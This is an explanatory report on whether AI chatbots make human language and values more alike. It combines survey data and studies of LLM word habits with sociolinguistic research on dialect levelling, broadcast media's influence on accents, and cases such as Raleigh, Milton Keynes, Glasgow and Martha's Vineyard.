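# Whether AI chatbots are making human language and values more alike

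## What homogenization means and why chatbots might cause it

Homogenization is a decrease in the differences between people's words, ideas or values. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have been asking whether chatbots cause it. A handful of companies make the chatbots that most people use, and the text these chatbots produce has recognizable patterns. For example, it contains "delve" and "meticulous" more often than people's writing did before, and the opinions in it are closer to those of some populations than others. If enough people adopt these patterns, their language and perhaps their values could become more alike.

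*The convergence paradox* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses that homogenization describes groups. It cites a controlled experiment in which judges rated stories as more creative when the writers had help from AI, but those stories also resembled each other more. Asking users whether ChatGPT has made their own writing duller therefore will not settle whether chatbots make people's writing more alike.

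### How a chatbot comes by its habits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. Post-training then fits the model for a purpose such as conversation. In one part of this stage, called learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. This also tends to narrow the range of answers. Finally, the company builds a product around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT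 is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

Everyone who talks to the same model is therefore using the same weights. The model picks its words partly by chance, so two people who ask the same question seldom get identical text, but the odds behind each pick are the same for both unless their instructions or earlier messages change them. While a human editor who overuses "meticulous" can leave it in a few hundred manuscripts, a model that overuses it repeats it across millions of conversations.

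### How many people use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily, including 4% who do so "almost constantly". The share using chatbots was 33% in the summer of 2024, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT, 24% use Google's Gemini and 17% use Microsoft's Copilot. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Searching for information is the most common purpose (42% of adults), while 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

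OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

### The best-known statement of the worry

Three researchers at the University of Southern California, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), make the most prominent case in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The text used to train the models overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and training then favours the frequent patterns in that text and smooths over the rare ones. They argue that people who rely on the same few models drift towards the same patterns in language, perspective and reasoning. On their account, people would converge on the norms of English-speaking, prosperous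 populations rather than a neutral average of humanity.

They also explain why LLMs might homogenize people more than schools, books or search engines did. Those also spread uniform knowledge, but each person had to absorb and apply it, and varied it in the process. An LLM can supply the finished wording and argument.

The journal labels the article "Opinion", and it contains no new data, so its argument depends on the studies it reviews. These vary widely in how directly they address the worry. In one, researchers put questions from values surveys to the model GPT-3.5 in 1,000 runs and got answers that varied much less than people's do. This result describes the model and doesn't show that using it changes people. In another, people who wrote alongside a model with a built-in opinion of social media shifted towards that opinion in a survey afterwards, but the study measured this effect only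 over a short time. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects as an open question and note the lack of studies that follow users over years.

They also say that too much variety makes coordination and communication harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak nonstandard dialects.

### Shift, narrowing and lock-in

The complaint that AI makes everyone sound the same combines three claims. The first is that people have shifted: on average, they now use more of the wording, or hold more of the opinions, that chatbots favour. The second is that people differ less from one another than they did, which is homogenization in the strict sense. The third and strongest is lock-in, meaning that the result has become dominant and very hard to reverse.

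A shift, a narrowing and lock-in each need different evidence. A count of "delve" in a million abstracts can show a shift, but researchers have to compare writers with each other to show a narrowing. Showing lock-in would take a record long enough to establish that the change resists reversal, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

Some arithmetic shows how far a shift can go without any narrowing. Take two variants, that is, two ways to say the same thing, such as "explore" and "delve into". Suppose that "delve into" rises from 5% of uses to 20%. The average has moved towards the chatbots, yet the language has become more mixed. Entropy measures this mixture: it is the average uncertainty about which variant will come next. It is zero when everyone always uses the same variant and reaches its maximum, one bit, when the two are equally common. If p is the newcomer's share, then

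H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is about 0.29 bits (0.22 + 0.07) when the newcomer's share is 5%, and about 0.72 bits when it is 20%. It falls again only when the newcomer nears dominance.

| Share of the newcomer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |

Programmers' choice of random seeds is a real case from the far side of that peak. A random seed is a number that starts a program's random choices, so that others can repeat the result. Programmers mostly treat the number as arbitrary, and many have long picked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public submissions to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform. By Burtch's trend line, about 42% of the submissions with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT appeared.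 By May 2026 the share was 91.9%. For a simplified choice between 42 and any other number, entropy fell from 0.98 bits to 0.41. The shift did reduce variety here, because the share using 42 started near one half.

Burtch compared the contestants' submissions by their literal code and by a representation of the approach behind it. After ChatGPT's release, code within contests grew more similar, but the trend for approaches did not change significantly. Burtch suggests that contestants tell the assistant which method to use and leave the random seed and variable names to it, so those details converge on the model's defaults while the methods stay varied. If contestants also left the method to the assistant, their approaches could converge too.

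For traits that come as numbers, such as the average length of a writer's sentences, the usual measure of spread is variance. It is the average squared distance of each person from the group's mean:

σ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Homogenization reduces the variance among writers. If every writer's sentences grow by three words, the mean rises by three but the variance doesn't change. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) compared texts before and after LLMs polished or rewrote them, and found that the variance of writing complexity dropped by 21–50%. This finding covers only texts that a model has revised, so it leaves open how the same people write without help.

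### Who uses which variant

The entropy figures can also mislead, because they pool everyone's words and so don't show who uses which. If "delve into" has a 20% share, pooled entropy is 0.72 bits whether everyone chooses it one time in five, in which case people do not differ at all, or a fifth of people always choose it and the rest never do.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing writers in pairs. It represents each writer's style as the probabilities of choosing each variant, measures the difference between two writers' probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and averages the result over all pairs. Two writers with identical habits score zero, and two who share no variant score one bit. In the example above, the population where everyone chooses "delve into" one time in five scores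 zero, while the divided population scores about 0.32.

Their mathematical model of writers who share one LLM shows how the measures can come apart. In a simple version, each writer has a preferred style r and the LLM has a fixed style q. With repeated use the writer approaches

(1 − λ)r + λq,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the writer conforms. Say that one writer would choose "delve into" 2% of the time and another 30%, that the LLM does so 40% of the time, and that λ is a quarter for both. They end up at 11.5% and 32.5%. Their average has risen from 16% to 22%, and the gap between them has shrunk from 28 points to 21. Meanwhile the entropy of their pooled words has gone up, from 0.63 bits to 0.76. Someone with only the pooled counts would report growing variety in two people whom the LLM had in fact drawn together.

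If both sides conform partially and to the same degree, some of the gap between them remains however long they use the LLM. It closes completely if both conform fully. Thejaswi and colleagues ran the model on synthetic data and did not estimate λ for real writers, so the model shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

### The chain that has to hold

Several things must happen in turn for chatbots to homogenize human language and values. Chatbots from different companies must favor similar language or values, and people must encounter these preferences often. People must then adopt them in what they write, say or believe. The preferences must also spread from users to people who don't use chatbots, and new models must learn them back from human text. Shared preferences, exposure and adoption would be enough to cause a shift among users. Making the whole population more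 alike would take more, and the change would become locked in only if people didn't tire of it as they do of other fashions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how models answer open-ended questions, found that different leading models often give very similar answers. People may therefore not escape one model's habits by switching to another, and having several chatbots on the market may do less to preserve variety.

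Exposure to AI writing is the least doubtful part of the argument, and it extends well beyond chatbot users. Six in ten American adults told Pew they read the AI summaries above search results. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection program found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of English-language web pages from July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Detectors make mistakes, and this one also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but an error rate of that size could not account for the rise.

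Adoption is harder to show, because a document full of AI-favoured words may be one that a chatbot wrote. Unscripted speech avoids this problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report that words ChatGPT favours rose abruptly in podcast conversations after its release. In their experiment, 496 people took up a chatbot's words after a brief exchange and kept using them after a distracting task. Both results support a shift, but neither analysis compares speakers with one another.

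There is much less evidence on whether the habit spreads to people who don't use chatbots. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the university, Sourati describes a plausible way it could. Someone whose acquaintances all speak in a certain way would feel pressure to match them, because their way of talking would seem more credible. If that pressure is weak, chatbots could make people as a whole *less* alike. For example, if everyone said "delve into" 5% of the time, and the half of the population who use chatbots went up to 35%, the average would rise to 20%, but two groups that used to talk the same way would now differ by 30 points.

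New models can hardly avoid training on text that earlier models wrote or influenced, because it makes up so much of the recent web. But learning the earlier models' tilt from that text does not by itself make people more alike. In the model of Thejaswi and colleagues, when all writers conform equally, retraining the LLM on their output changes the style they converge towards and leaves the differences between them the same as with a fixed LLM. In practice, the effect depends partly on how developers filter their training text, and many of them disclose little about it.

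## How contact between speakers levels dialects

Most of what linguists know about how people pick up and pass on each other's speech comes from dialect contact, which happens when people who speak differently but understand each other start living side by side. Contact often leads to levelling, in which fewer variants of a sound, word or grammatical form stay in use. Sometimes it also leads to koineization, in which a new common dialect forms out of the mixture.

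### From one conversation to a lasting habit

An American who says "sidewalk" and an English person who says "pavement" usually know both words, so they can understand each other without switching, but one of them may well switch in time. Trudgill (1986) uses this example in *Dialects in Contact* to introduce accommodation, in which speakers adjust their speech towards or away from that of the person they are talking to. The social psychologist Howard Giles had proposed in 1973 that people make their accent more like someone's when they want that person's approval, and less like it when they want to show distance or disapproval.

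Linguists can measure this within single conversations. Trudgill describes a study in which Nikolas Coupland compared the speech of a travel agency assistant in Cardiff, Wales, with that of 51 of her customers. The assistant varied her pronunciation of sounds such as the "h" in "house" and the "t" in "better" to suit the customer, so consistently that her pronunciation was almost as good a guide to the customers' class and education as theirs was.

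People do not accommodate on everything, though. Trudgill measured his own speech in interviews he had recorded in Norwich, in the east of England. The more often his interviewees replaced "t" with a glottal stop, the catch in the throat that many English people use in the middle of "bottle", the more often he did too. But his vowel in words like "path" hardly changed. He thinks this is because people in Norwich already vary their "t" with the formality of the occasion, and so are more aware of it.

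Most such adjustments end with the conversation. But someone who moves to a new region makes the same ones every day, and over time they can become that person's normal way of talking. Trudgill calls this long-term accommodation. Newcomers do most of the adjusting, towards the speech of the settled majority.

*Creating a new town koine* (Kerswill and Williams, 2000) reviews evidence that adults can borrow words and make small changes to their vowels, but are unlikely to make major changes to their sound system or grammar. Children can make such changes until about puberty. They also have more reason to, because they are still working out whom they want to resemble. When families from many places move to the same area, the children hear many different variants at home and in the street. As they spend more time with one another and less with their parents, they settle on fewer variants than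 their parents used, a process linguists call focusing.

### Majority forms and the dispute over identity

Trudgill later built these steps into a theory of how colonial dialects form, which he set out most fully in *New-Dialect Formation* (2004). His main case is New Zealand, where settlers from many parts of Britain and Ireland arrived in the mid-19th century. The theory has three stages, roughly one per generation:

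1. The adult settlers accommodate to each other and drop some of their most local forms.
2. Their children grow up with no common model to copy. Each child puts together an individual mixture, so speech varies widely between children and even within one child.
3. The next generation settles on one variant for each feature, usually the one that most people in the original mixture used.

Trudgill (2008), in *Colonial dialect contact in the history of European languages*, argues that accommodation in face-to-face talk is "quasi-automatic" and that identity plays no part in forming new dialects. In his account, the majority's forms prevail because everyone hears them more often. He draws on European languages that spread before the 16th century, when it would be hard to argue that settlers were trying to express a national identity. If he is right, people can adopt a variant from speakers they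 neither admire nor wish to resemble, as long as they hear it often enough.

Other linguists objected. Coupland (2008), in *The delicate constitution of identity in face-to-face accommodation*, accepts that settlers from scattered places could hardly have agreed to sound like New Zealanders, but points out that Giles's theory was always about motives. People tend to converge by default, though they can hold back, and listeners notice when they do. A habit can be nearly automatic and still help someone get along with a neighbour. Schneider (2008), in *Accommodation versus identity*, complains that Trudgill's concept of identity is too narrow. Wales, who reviewed the 2004 book for *Times Higher Education*, doubted that anyone could say objectively what proportions of each variant were enough to decide the outcome.

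The dispute bears on who can change a language. If frequency alone decides, the larger group's speech prevails, but if people give extra weight to speakers with prestige, a small group can make a much larger one speak more like it.

### A mathematical test on New Zealand English

Baxter, Blythe, Croft and McKane tested the frequency account in 2009. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral evolution*, explains the reasoning with a simple model borrowed from genetics. Each speaker remembers a fixed number of past uses of the variants for a given meaning. To express that meaning, the speaker repeats one of these uses, picked at random, and the new use replaces another random one in memory. The speaker may also store what the other person said. Nobody prefers any variant or gives one person's speech more weight than another's, so speakers' influence on each other depends only on who talks to whom and how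 often.

Even so, variety disappears. Once the last remembered use of a variant drops out of everyone's memory, that variant is gone, and unless people invent new ones, a single variant eventually takes over. The probability that a given variant is the winner equals its share at the start:

P(variant wins) = x₀,

where x₀ is the starting share. A form that 70% of settlers used would therefore win seven times in ten.

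The majority variant is therefore likely to win for any one feature, but not for all of them. Suppose a dialect has ten features, and for each one 70% of the settlers use the same variant. The chance that the majority variant wins for all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. On average, the minority variant would win for three of them.

In New Zealand, two variants that started in the minority did win. Using Trudgill's estimates of the starting shares, the team calculated that this result was about a tenth as likely as the most probable one, in which every majority variant won. But there were many possible results, each improbable on its own, and those less likely than the real one had a combined probability of 74%. Frequency alone can therefore explain which variants won.

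The frequency-only model explains the speed of the change much less well. New Zealand English took shape in about 50 years, in a community of roughly 100,000 or more speakers. When both people in a conversation adjust to each other equally, the time the model takes to reach uniformity grows in proportion to the number of speakers. It also depends on how quickly they forget old uses, but not on who knows whom. Experiments on infants suggest that the forgetting time is more than two days. If the time to uniformity were just the forgetting time multiplied by the number of speakers, two days and 100,000 people would give about 550 years. Blythe concludes that the model is probably wrong for New Zealand, though the right figure for forgetting is very uncertain.

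*Fast fixation without fast networks* (2012), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that a variant can take over much sooner if some speakers influence others more than others influence them. Prestige could produce such an imbalance, but the calculation does not show that it did so in New Zealand. A chatbot that talks with millions of people, and whose habits stay fixed between updates, would be an extreme case of unequal influence.

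The result also doesn't quite rule out accommodation as the only cause. The 2009 model assumes that people use variants in proportion to how often they remember hearing them. Accommodating speakers might instead exaggerate these proportions, for example by using the most common variant even more often than they hear it. But Blythe reports that models with such exaggeration generally matched the New Zealand outcomes less well.

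### Raleigh, North Carolina

Raleigh had a stable Southern accent until technology companies arrived. The NC State article *So Long, Drawl* dates the change to the opening of Research Triangle Park in 1959 and the arrival of IBM soon afterwards. Thousands of professionals moved in from Northern states, and their children joined the local schools.

Dodsworth and Kohn (2012), in *Urban rejection of the vernacular*, analysed interviews with 59 white-collar Raleigh natives from three generations, the oldest of whom had reached adulthood before the newcomers came. They measured the vowels in words like "beet", "bit", "bait", "bet" and "bat". In the traditional accent, "kid" can sound like "kee-yid", and the vowels of "bait" and "bet" overlap or trade places. All five vowels moved away from their Southern positions, starting with the first generation to grow up alongside the newcomers. That generation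 did not show the wide variability, between people or within one person's speech, that Trudgill's theory predicts for it.

Since the interviews began only in 2008, the researchers inferred the change by comparing older and younger people. This works if people mostly keep the accent they grew up with. If older residents had also lost some of their Southern vowels, the comparison would understate the change.

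*Retreat from the Southern Vowel Shift in Raleigh, NC* (Dodsworth, 2013) extended the analysis to 108 speakers and more than 23,000 vowels. Southern features were common among people born in the 1940s and had almost vanished among those born by the mid-1980s. Year of birth was the strongest social influence on all five vowels. Professionals led the change in three of them, but parents' occupations had no significant effect. Men and women changed at nearly the same rate. The comparison between occupations is weak because the sample had 85 professionals and only nine blue-collar workers.

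Dodsworth's explanation centres on school. In the university's article she says that accent depends largely on the people you are "seeing every single day and having to get along with", and much less on your parents or the radio. In the northern suburbs, which grew up around the new industry, several people born in the 1980s recalled having no elementary-school classmates born in Raleigh.

The statistical evidence for this explanation is mixed. Among people born between 1950 and 1969, the neighbourhood of their high school made a significant difference to only one of the five vowels, but only six of these speakers came from the northern suburbs. Dodsworth and Benton (2017), in *Social network cohesion and the retreat from Southern vowels in Raleigh*, found clearer effects when they mapped the social networks of 160 speakers. People whose networks lay closer to the city's old core kept more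 of the Southern vowels, and people with similar networks had similar vowels.

William Labov, a founder of modern sociolinguistics, raised a more general doubt about face-to-face contact. If a change passed from person to person, it should slow down as it moved away from its source. But Labov found that change in Philadelphia ran at much the same rate in different social classes. Dodsworth sees a similar uniformity in Raleigh and considers its cause largely unknown.

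The Raleigh case cannot settle the argument between Trudgill and his critics either, because frequency and prestige both favoured the newcomers' speech. There were many newcomers, but they also had professional jobs, and Southern vowels carry a stigma across the United States.

It is also unclear whether people within Raleigh became more alike, since they once shared a Southern system and their grandchildren share one without regional features. Raleigh's speech clearly became more like that of other American cities, and presumably less like that of the surrounding countryside, where the accent has lasted better.

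### Milton Keynes, England

The British government designated Milton Keynes as a new town in 1967, when 40,000 people lived on the site, about 80 kilometres from London. By 1990 the population was about 145,000. Roughly three-quarters of those who moved there before 1989 came from the south-east of England, including about a third from London. Kerswill and Williams could watch a dialect form there instead of reconstructing the process generations later.

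In 1991 the researchers recorded 48 children, eight boys and eight girls at each of the ages four, eight and twelve. All had been born in the town or arrived before they were two. The researchers also recorded each child's main caregiver, nearly always the mother, and six elderly people who had always lived in the area. They scored ten features of pronunciation. The families were largely working-class, so the results may not hold for the town's middle class.

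One of these features was the vowel in "goat". Younger people in the south-east were moving the end of this vowel forward in the mouth, so that "coke" could sound like "cake". The table gives the share of words with this vowel in which speakers kept an older pronunciation.

| Group | Older "goat" vowels |
|---|---|
| Caregivers | 60% |
| Four-year-olds | 56% |
| Eight-year-olds | 33% |
| Twelve-year-olds | 28% |

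Only the four-year-olds spoke much like their mothers. Across the whole sample, children's scores did not correlate significantly with their caregivers' scores. Among the twelve-year-olds, the children who used the new vowel most were sociable and had plenty of friends at school, while those who used it least included two boys described as loners. This comparison rests on only ten children, but it fits earlier research on social networks.

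The children's scores also covered a smaller range than their caregivers' did, apart from those of two four-year-olds with Scottish parents. The caregivers' speech reflected the different places they had come from, and the children's did so much less. In this case, the average moved and people also became more alike.

A child's accent can change quickly. James, whose parents came from Perth in Scotland, had a Scottish accent when the researchers first recorded him at age four. Eighteen months later he sounded much like his southern English classmates. He had even stopped using the standard "th" sound, which he used most of the time in the first recording, and said "free" for "three" as they did.

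Many of the features that spread among the children were already common among their parents, as Trudgill's theory predicts. The vowel in "mouth" was an exception. Most mothers who had moved from elsewhere in the south-east began it with a sound like the vowel in "trap". The girls mostly used the standard British English vowel, which was rare among those mothers. Kerswill and Williams suggest that the children chose this vowel because it did not belong to any one of the regions their parents came from.

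The standard variant was also spreading across southern England at the time, so it might have become dominant in Milton Keynes even without the mixing. To check, Kerswill and Williams compared later recordings of 14-year-olds there with recordings from Reading, an established town of similar size. Teenagers used the standard variant in 83–89% of cases in Milton Keynes and 87–90% in Reading, while elderly people in both towns almost never did. But a few teenagers in Reading, where most of their families had lived for generations, still used the old local forms, which had disappeared completely in Milton Keynes. Very few Milton Keynes teenagers could even recognize the old accent.

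Within 25 years the new dialect was well developed but still incomplete. Children still pronounced the vowel in words like "thought" differently depending on where their parents came from, and those with London families used the London vowel most.

### What levelling takes

Other settlements show how much the timing of a common dialect depends on children having a stable group of peers. Kerswill and Williams describe Høyanger, a Norwegian factory town that grew from 120 people in 1916 to more than 2,200 in 1930. Its settlers spoke very different dialects, and managers lived apart from workers. A common dialect appeared only among the settlers' grandchildren. On Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic, families stay for about ten years on average and spend long summers back on the mainland. Their children keep more of their parents' dialects and mix them freely, and no common dialect has formed.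 In the English Fens, a thinly populated marshland that people settled in the 17th century without universal schooling, speakers are only now agreeing on whether "cut" and "put" have the same vowel.

Schools can also determine which way of speaking children converge on. The people who settled land reclaimed from the sea in the Netherlands spoke strong regional dialects, but their children grew up speaking something close to standard Dutch. The researcher who studied them attributes much of this to teaching in the standard language.

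Contact levels a dialect when speakers have many ordinary conversations with the same people over several years. It usually also takes a generation of children growing up together, and sometimes two. People can talk with a chatbot just as often, but children don't have to get along with it as they do with their classmates.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pronunciation, but words change more easily. The linguist J. K. Chambers followed Canadian children who had moved to England and found that they picked up British words, such as "queue" for "line-up", faster than British pronunciations. Adults can borrow words too, so a change in vocabulary, where chatbots' habits are easiest to see, may not require a new generation of speakers.

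## Broadcast speech, and when speakers resist a dominant group

The newcomers to Raleigh and Milton Keynes changed the speech of people they lived among and talked to every day. Broadcasters reach far more people, but their audience cannot answer them. Chatbots reach millions and also answer, so research on radio and television helps to show how much influence on speech depends on conversation. That influence also depends on whether people want to sound like the voice they hear, because some respond to a dominant way of speaking by moving away from it.

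### Words from television, accents from neighbours

In *Talk the Talk?*, an essay for the American broadcaster PBS, Chambers accepts that television spreads words. A seven-year-old can tell his father "you got punk'd" without having seen the MTV series *Punk'd*, because his siblings and friends say it. But Chambers thinks that most such words disappear about as fast as they arrive, and that there is "zero evidence" that television spreads sounds or grammar.

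He bases this on three cases where an effect ought to be obvious. Black residents of inner-city Philadelphia heard up to eight hours of standard American English a day on television and at school, yet Labov found that their dialect was drifting further from other dialects. Uptalk, which gives a statement the rising tone of a question, spread through the English-speaking world even though, according to Chambers, no national newsreader used it and no sitcom character used it regularly. The third case is Vincent, a hearing boy whose deaf parents signed to him and encouraged him to watch television so that he would learn to speak. He was still not speaking at three. Chambers says this is because broadcasters "never engage us in dialogue".

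These cases show that hearing a dialect is not enough to make people adopt it, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Vincent had to learn a first spoken language, which is much harder than picking up a new pronunciation in a language one already speaks. The claim of "zero evidence" was also too strong. Stuart-Smith, in *The view from the couch*, cites research from 1981 in which Brazilians who reported more exposure to the media used more standard grammar, though a similar study of Italian dialect speakers found no link. Linguists in Germany, Japan and elsewhere have often attributed the decline of regional dialects partly to broadcasting, usually alongside schooling and mobility. Stuart-Smith thinks the English-speaking sceptics were arguing against a crude theory in which the media imprint behaviour on passive viewers. Media researchers had begun to abandon that theory by 1955.

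In 2003 the American sociolinguist Penelope Eckert suggested, as a compromise, that some changes may need repeated exposure through regular social contact, while speakers can take others "right off the shelf". *The mediated innovation model* (Sayers, 2014) reviews attempts to sort changes into these two kinds. New Zealanders have taken up American words such as "truck" for "lorry" while their vowels have continued to diverge from American ones, as the sceptics would expect. The sceptics have more trouble explaining "be like", as in "I was like, no way!". Some linguists count it as part of the core grammar of English, yet it appeared in distant countries at about the same time, and adolescents, who travel little, led the change. Most of the research Sayers reviews inferred a role for the media from this pattern without asking the speakers what they watched.

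Access to the media does not explain who adopts an expression. In Glasgow, the linguist Ronald Macaulay found that middle-class girls used "be like" most and working-class boys did not use it at all, although both groups could watch the same American films.

Trudgill wrote in 2014 that the role of digital media in language change was of "no great interest in solving the big challenges of linguistics". Ilbury (2025), in *Social media and Sociolinguistic Change*, considers this position untenable now that digital communication is everywhere.

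### A London soap opera in Glasgow

The main evidence against the sceptics also comes from Glasgow, where three consonant changes typical of working-class London speech have spread among young people. Speakers say "f" for the "th" in "think", "v" for the "th" in "brother", and a vowel in place of the "l" in "milk". Linguists had heard occasional examples in the city since the 1950s, but the changes began to spread rapidly only towards the end of the century. By 2003 the "f" and the vowel each made up about a third of cases.

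Contact with English people did not seem to explain this. Middle-class Glaswegians had more contact but kept their Scottish consonants, while working-class adolescents, who seldom left the city, used the London consonants most.

*Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) tested whether television had contributed. In 2003 the researchers recorded 36 adolescents, aged about 10 to 15, and 12 adults from one working-class inner-city district as they read out a list of words and chatted with a friend. They also asked the participants about their social lives, their contact with people elsewhere and the programmes they watched and liked. The adolescents reported watching about three hours of television a day, and their favourite programmes included *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in a fictional part of London's East End.

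In *Bridging the gap(s)*, Stuart-Smith (2017) ranks the factors that predicted use of the new consonants. The strongest was linguistic context, such as the sound's position in a word, followed by taking part in the local street culture and then by strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*. Contact with friends and relatives in England was a weaker predictor.

*Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, the project's final report to its funder, found that adolescents who liked *EastEnders*, or named its characters as their favourites, were more likely to say "f" for "th". The link held whichever way the team measured contact with England. Watching the programme did not by itself predict this pronunciation. Attachment to programmes set in northern England or abroad had no link, or a negative one, with the new consonants.

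The adolescents did not seem to be copying an accent they admired. Most disliked the London accent, and more frequent viewers of *EastEnders* rated a recording of it lower. When the researchers asked them to imitate a leading actor from the programme, they did it badly, and only one placed him in London. They also talked little about television with their friends. In the age group that mentioned it most, talk about television made up about 7% of the girls' words, and Stuart-Smith found no borrowed catchphrases in any of the 18 conversations. Some adolescents already used the "f" more than several *EastEnders* characters did. Stuart-Smith concludes that television can speed up a change already under way in a community, but she has no settled explanation of how.

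Even this limited effect calls for caution. According to the final report, adolescents who already spoke this way may simply have been drawn to London programmes. For the "v" in "brother", the link with television depended on one boy, who used it about 80% of the time, while the others averaged around 10%. A year later the team returned to 23 of the younger participants. In a first analysis that considered only television, those who named *EastEnders* or its characters as favourites now used the "f" *less*. Television was also linked to only a few changes, none of them in vowels.

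In the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change*, Stuart-Smith says that the media's impact "is weaker than that of actual social interaction". This is consistent with the finding that the soap opera predicted the new consonants better than contact with England did, because the interaction that counted most was with other young Glaswegians.

### Martha's Vineyard

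The Glasgow adolescents took up features of an accent they disliked, but on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, islanders who resented outsiders tended to have stronger local accents. When Labov studied the island in the early 1960s, fishing had declined, work was scarce, and mainlanders were buying up houses for the summer. He listened to the vowels in words like "right" and "now", which many islanders began with a sound closer to the "a" in "about". He scored each vowel from 0 upwards by how far it had moved toward that sound, and multiplied the averages by 100.

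| Attitude to the island | People | Score for "right" | Score for "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 63 | 62 |
| Neutral | 19 | 32 | 42 |
| Negative | 6 | 9 | 8 |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Variation*, lecture notes on the study, reports that the scores were low among the oldest islanders, peaked among those aged 31 to 45, and dropped again among the youngest. Labov argued that many of the less committed islanders had moved away by their thirties, while some of the young had yet to decide whether to stay. Of four 15-year-olds he interviewed, the two who intended to leave for careers in business scored between 0 and 40, and the two who hoped to return after college scored between 90 and 119. One islander said that a man with a strong local accent had talked that way "only since he came back from college."

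Labov judged speakers' attitudes himself from interviews, he classed only six people as negative, and the published averages do not show how much individuals varied. But the differences are large, and suggest that a community's speech can move away from a dominant group's even when the community depends on that group for its income.

They also show that whether speech is becoming more alike depends on which speakers one compares. Young islanders who took up the fishermen's vowel sounded more like the fishermen and less like mainlanders. The gap between the island and the mainland could therefore grow while the islanders who meant to stay became more alike.

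### An insult in a language laboratory

The change on Martha's Vineyard took decades, but Bourhis and Giles produced a similar reaction within one interview in 1977. Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe the experiment in *Communication, context, and consequence*. The participants were Welsh people who strongly valued their nationality and its language. They were learning Welsh, which only about a quarter of the population could speak. They sat in language laboratory booths while a man with a very English accent asked them survey questions in English. At one point he challenged their reasons for learning a "dying language with a dismal future".

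They spoke with broader Welsh accents in their replies than in their answers to an earlier, neutral question. Some added Welsh words and phrases. One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

Two later experiments in Belgium tested what provokes this reaction. The participants were Flemish students who also spoke French and English, and a French-speaking Belgian questioned them in English. In the first experiment, about half switched to Flemish, but only if they had known from the start that he was hostile to Flemish aims and the investigator had also drawn attention to the two groups. In the second, the speaker switched to French for his hostile question, and nearly all the students switched to Flemish.

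Glasgow viewers of *EastEnders* picked up consonants from its accent even though they disliked it, which may be because the show did not insult them. Chatbots are mostly polite and do not belong to a rival nation, so on this evidence most users would have little reason to make their language less like a chatbot's during a conversation. That could change if a chatbot corrected someone's dialect, or if people came to see AI as a threat to their work or community.

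### Covert prestige

Standard speech has overt prestige, meaning that schools teach it, employers expect it, and most people say it is correct. A nonstandard form can have covert prestige, meaning that a group values it as a sign of toughness, loyalty or local belonging, even if its members would call it bad English. Labov (1990), in *The intersection of sex and social class*, proposes as a general principle that men use more nonstandard forms than women where a language is stable. Sociolinguists have often used covert prestige to explain this difference.

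The new consonants in Glasgow had this kind of value. They had become associated with tough, capable urban youth, in contrast to "posh" middle-class speech. People usually move towards standard pronunciation when they read aloud, but these adolescents used more of the London forms when reading the word list than when chatting with friends. Stuart-Smith suggests that they were performing an identity for a university fieldworker, on a task that reminded them of school. Spelling probably contributed too. The traditional local form of "think" is "hink", but seeing "th" on the page seems to have discouraged the "h", so they used "f" instead.

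The local "h" also limited the spread of the new "f". The "h" occurs at the beginning and in the middle of words but never at the end, where "f" was most common. So a group can resist an outside form without being hostile to it, simply because its members already use a local alternative.

Chatbots mostly write in polished standard language, so their wording has overt prestige. This helps in a job application, but the same words could count against a speaker among friends who value sounding local or unschooled.

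### Neighbours, broadcasters and chatbots

| | Neighbours | Broadcasters | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Both sides talk and adjust | One-way | Two-way, but the user's speech leaves the model's weights unchanged during the chat |
| Shared identity | Often strong | Sometimes felt, as with soap characters | Weak, though some users grow attached |
| Distinct voices | Many | Many presenters and characters | A few widely used models with similar habits |
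| Age of those exposed | All ages, from birth | All ages, from early childhood | Mostly teenagers and adults so far |
| Medium | Speech | Mostly speech | Mostly text, some speech |

Chambers's main argument against television's influence on language, that viewers cannot hold a dialogue with it, does not apply to chatbots. Chatbots might therefore change people's language more than television did, although a typed answer has no accent to pick up.

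Several predictions follow, and researchers could test them.

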